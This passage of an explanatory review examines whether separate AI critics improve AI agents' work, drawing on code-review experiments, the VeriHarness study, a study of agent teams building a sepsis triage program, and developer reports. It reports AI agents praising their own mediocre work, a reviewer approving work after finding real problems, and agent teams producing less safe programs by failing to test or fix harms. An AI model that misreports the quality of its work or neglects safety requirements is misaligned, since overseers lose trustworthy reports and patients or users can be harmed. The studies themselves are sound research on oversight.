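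GPT-5.5's review did harm mainly by breaking working programs. It fixed three of Claude's ten failing drafts, as many as Claude fixed itself. In one case, it replaced a working solution based on a sorted list with a new design that failed the tests. The critics had to return a complete program every time, which may have encouraged such rewrites. If the critic had only reported problems, Claude could have rejected the change, although it could also have rejected a justified one.

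A fairer comparison would use critics of equal ability. Lu and colleagues compared many more models and found that verifiers helped more when they came from a different family than the model that wrote the work, though the writing models differed in ability. Gorbett and colleagues, however, found that choosing a critic from another family barely reduced false agreement. For a developer with one strong model and one weak one, the evidence favours the strong model as critic, even if it also wrote the work.

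### The same model with new evidence

*VeriHarness* tests how much new evidence helps a critic that is the same model as the author. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each play both roles on long office and programming tasks. The author attempts each task ten times. The critic then compares the attempts with each other and with the source files, without access to a reference answer.

Agreement among Claude's attempts was a poor sign of correctness. On a set of banking, consulting and legal tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong. When the attempts disagreed, at least one had the correct value 74% of the time, but the most common value was correct only 47% of the time, so a majority vote would discard many correct answers.

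The critic works in three separate sessions. The first looks for claims on which the attempts disagree and checks them against the files. The second looks for errors in the claims they share. The third reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it. In the paper's example, the task is to find a company's revenue, and two attempts report 100 million dollars while one reports 120 million. The first session finds that the 100 million came from a draft and that the final report gives 120 million. The second finds that all three attempts gave the wrong currency, which should be euros.

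The averages over five benchmarks, each on its own scale, are:

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no critic | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Critic compares attempts by reading them | 49.5 | 51.2 |
| Critic with files and tools, but no set procedure | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| *VeriHarness*, choosing an attempt | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| *VeriHarness*, choosing and correcting | 53.4 | 56.1 |
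| Best of the ten attempts, chosen by the grader | 62.7 | 63.1 |

A critic that could open the files and run code did about as well as one that compared the attempts by reading them. The larger gains came when the critic also had a procedure and written instructions on common errors, such as a growth rate that covers different years from its label. Removing these instructions lowered the full system's average for Claude from 56.1 to 53.8. Even with them, the critic's choice of attempt gained less than a third of what always choosing the best attempt would have gained.

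Splitting the review into separate sessions mattered less. When one session did both kinds of checking, the average fell by only 0.8 points for each model. Both versions of the critic already worked outside the author's conversation, so the full effect of separating critic from author could be larger.

Errors that all ten attempts shared remained the hardest to catch. In about 70% of the cases where the critic upheld a shared error, evidence of the mistake was available, but the critic had checked a correct earlier result instead of the later step where the mistake occurred. In the fence calculation, this would be like confirming that 30 divided by 3 is 10 without checking whether the number of gaps equals the number of posts.

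The researchers then let Claude rewrite its checking instructions after seeing which errors it had missed on practice tasks. On new tasks, the rewritten instructions scored 6.8 points higher than human-written ones on one benchmark and 3.7 points higher on another. In separate runs on the two benchmarks, Claude added the same warning that a recalculation does not confirm the ten attempts just by agreeing with them. A model can apparently learn about some of its own blind spots from graded mistakes, without a change to its weights.

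*VeriHarness* never used a different model as critic, so it can't show whether one would have caught more of the shared errors. It also needs ten attempts per task, which is expensive even before the review begins. For Claude, choosing an attempt added an average of $3.92 per task, and correcting it cost about three times as much.

### Reviewers in a team of agents

When agents divide up a task and each part has its own critic, the critics can miss faults in how the parts fit together. Suppose one agent writes a function that excludes the last day of a period, and says so in the comments, but another agent writes a report that assumes the function includes that day. A critic that sees only the function or only the report may find nothing wrong.

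*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of review in teams of AI agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep average costs to at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between them. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same model but each in its own conversation.

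The teams usually produced less safe programs. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gaps were 36 and 35 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and only about five points and one point with two older or smaller Claude models.

The researchers then added reviewers who had to approve each coder's work before it counted as finished. In one version every coder had a dedicated reviewer, in another the coders reviewed each other, and in a third the manager reviewed everything. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. A second task, in which agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, gave similar results.

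In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. In the sepsis task, this made the teams about as safe as a single agent. The written requirements alone helped inconsistently.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' logs to find out why the teams did worse. Agents in teams less often tested the complete program on real data, less often noticed that it missed patients, and less often tried to fix the problem when they noticed it. Across all five models, the single agent's detection rate for sepsis cases was 24.1 percentage points higher than the team's. The difference shrank to 3.9 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to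 fix it. The evidence for this explanation was much weaker in the news task.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that a separate conversation is enough to make a good critic. The reviewers had separate conversations and could reject work, but a single agent with no reviewer usually did better because it was more likely to test the whole program and act on what it found. However, the experiments compared a team with a single agent instead of self-critique with separate critique, and they involved a choice between conflicting goals, not plain errors. All the models also came from Anthropic.

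### What developers report

Companies that sell coding agents increasingly separate the author from the critic, and three of them described their experience in 2026. Their reports cover real products and much longer tasks than most experiments, but contain few controlled comparisons.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a separate agent review Devin's code. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that this reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, and that about 58% of them are severe. The company found that review works best if the two agents share no context beforehand. Yan says this is because a reviewer without the instructions can question a bad instruction, and because models reason less well when hours of earlier work fill their context.

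The second reason, which is unrelated to partiality, is that a fresh session could help a critic after a long task by giving it less to read. Song's short pieces of work would hardly have shown this benefit. But Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that shares Devin's context, nor for how many of the reported bugs were false alarms. The reviewer often reports new bugs in each further round, which could mean that it missed them before or that a critic told to look for bugs will keep reporting some.

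At Cognition, Devin decides which of the reviewer's findings to act on, because it has the user's instructions. This can prevent unwanted changes, but it also leaves the final decision to the author. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model that could see its earlier answer often kept it despite contrary advice. A separate critic therefore removes less of the author's bias if the author can dismiss its objections.

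In April 2026, GitHub introduced a reviewer for its Copilot coding agent, called Rubber Duck, that uses a different model from the agent. If the user has chosen a Claude model, GPT-5.4 reviews its plans, code and tests. GitHub's reason is that a model reviewing its own work is still limited by its own training. On a benchmark of difficult programming tasks, adding the reviewer to Claude Sonnet 4.6 closed 74.7% of the gap to the larger Claude Opus 4.6. On harder problems that involve at least three files, the reviewer raised the score by 3.8%.

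GitHub doesn't report how well a second Claude Sonnet session would have done as reviewer, so the improvement could come from having any review at all, from GPT-5.4's ability or from its different training. In May, GitHub (2026) added the reverse arrangement, in which a Claude model reviews the work when the user has chosen a GPT model. Having Claude review GPT's work was also the better arrangement in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, but GitHub uses different model versions, and its critic advises the model that wrote the program instead of rewriting the program itself.

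An engineer at Anthropic reported in March 2026 that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, especially in design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Giving the review to a separate agent reduced this leniency but didn't remove it. In early runs, the separate Claude reviewer found real problems, then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. To make the reviewer stricter, the engineer checked its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. The engineer found this much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

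This reviewer also had evidence that reading the code wouldn't have provided, because it clicked through the running application like a user. It checked the application against criteria that author and reviewer had agreed on before the work began. In one comparison, a single agent built a game-making program in which the game didn't respond to the player. The full system produced a playable game, but cost more than 20 times as much. The full system also had a planning agent and a much more detailed specification, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reviewer alone.

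Claude Opus 4.5 needed the reviewer throughout the work. After the switch to Opus 4.6, many tasks no longer needed it, and for those tasks it only added overhead. It still caught real problems in the parts that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet build reliably by itself.
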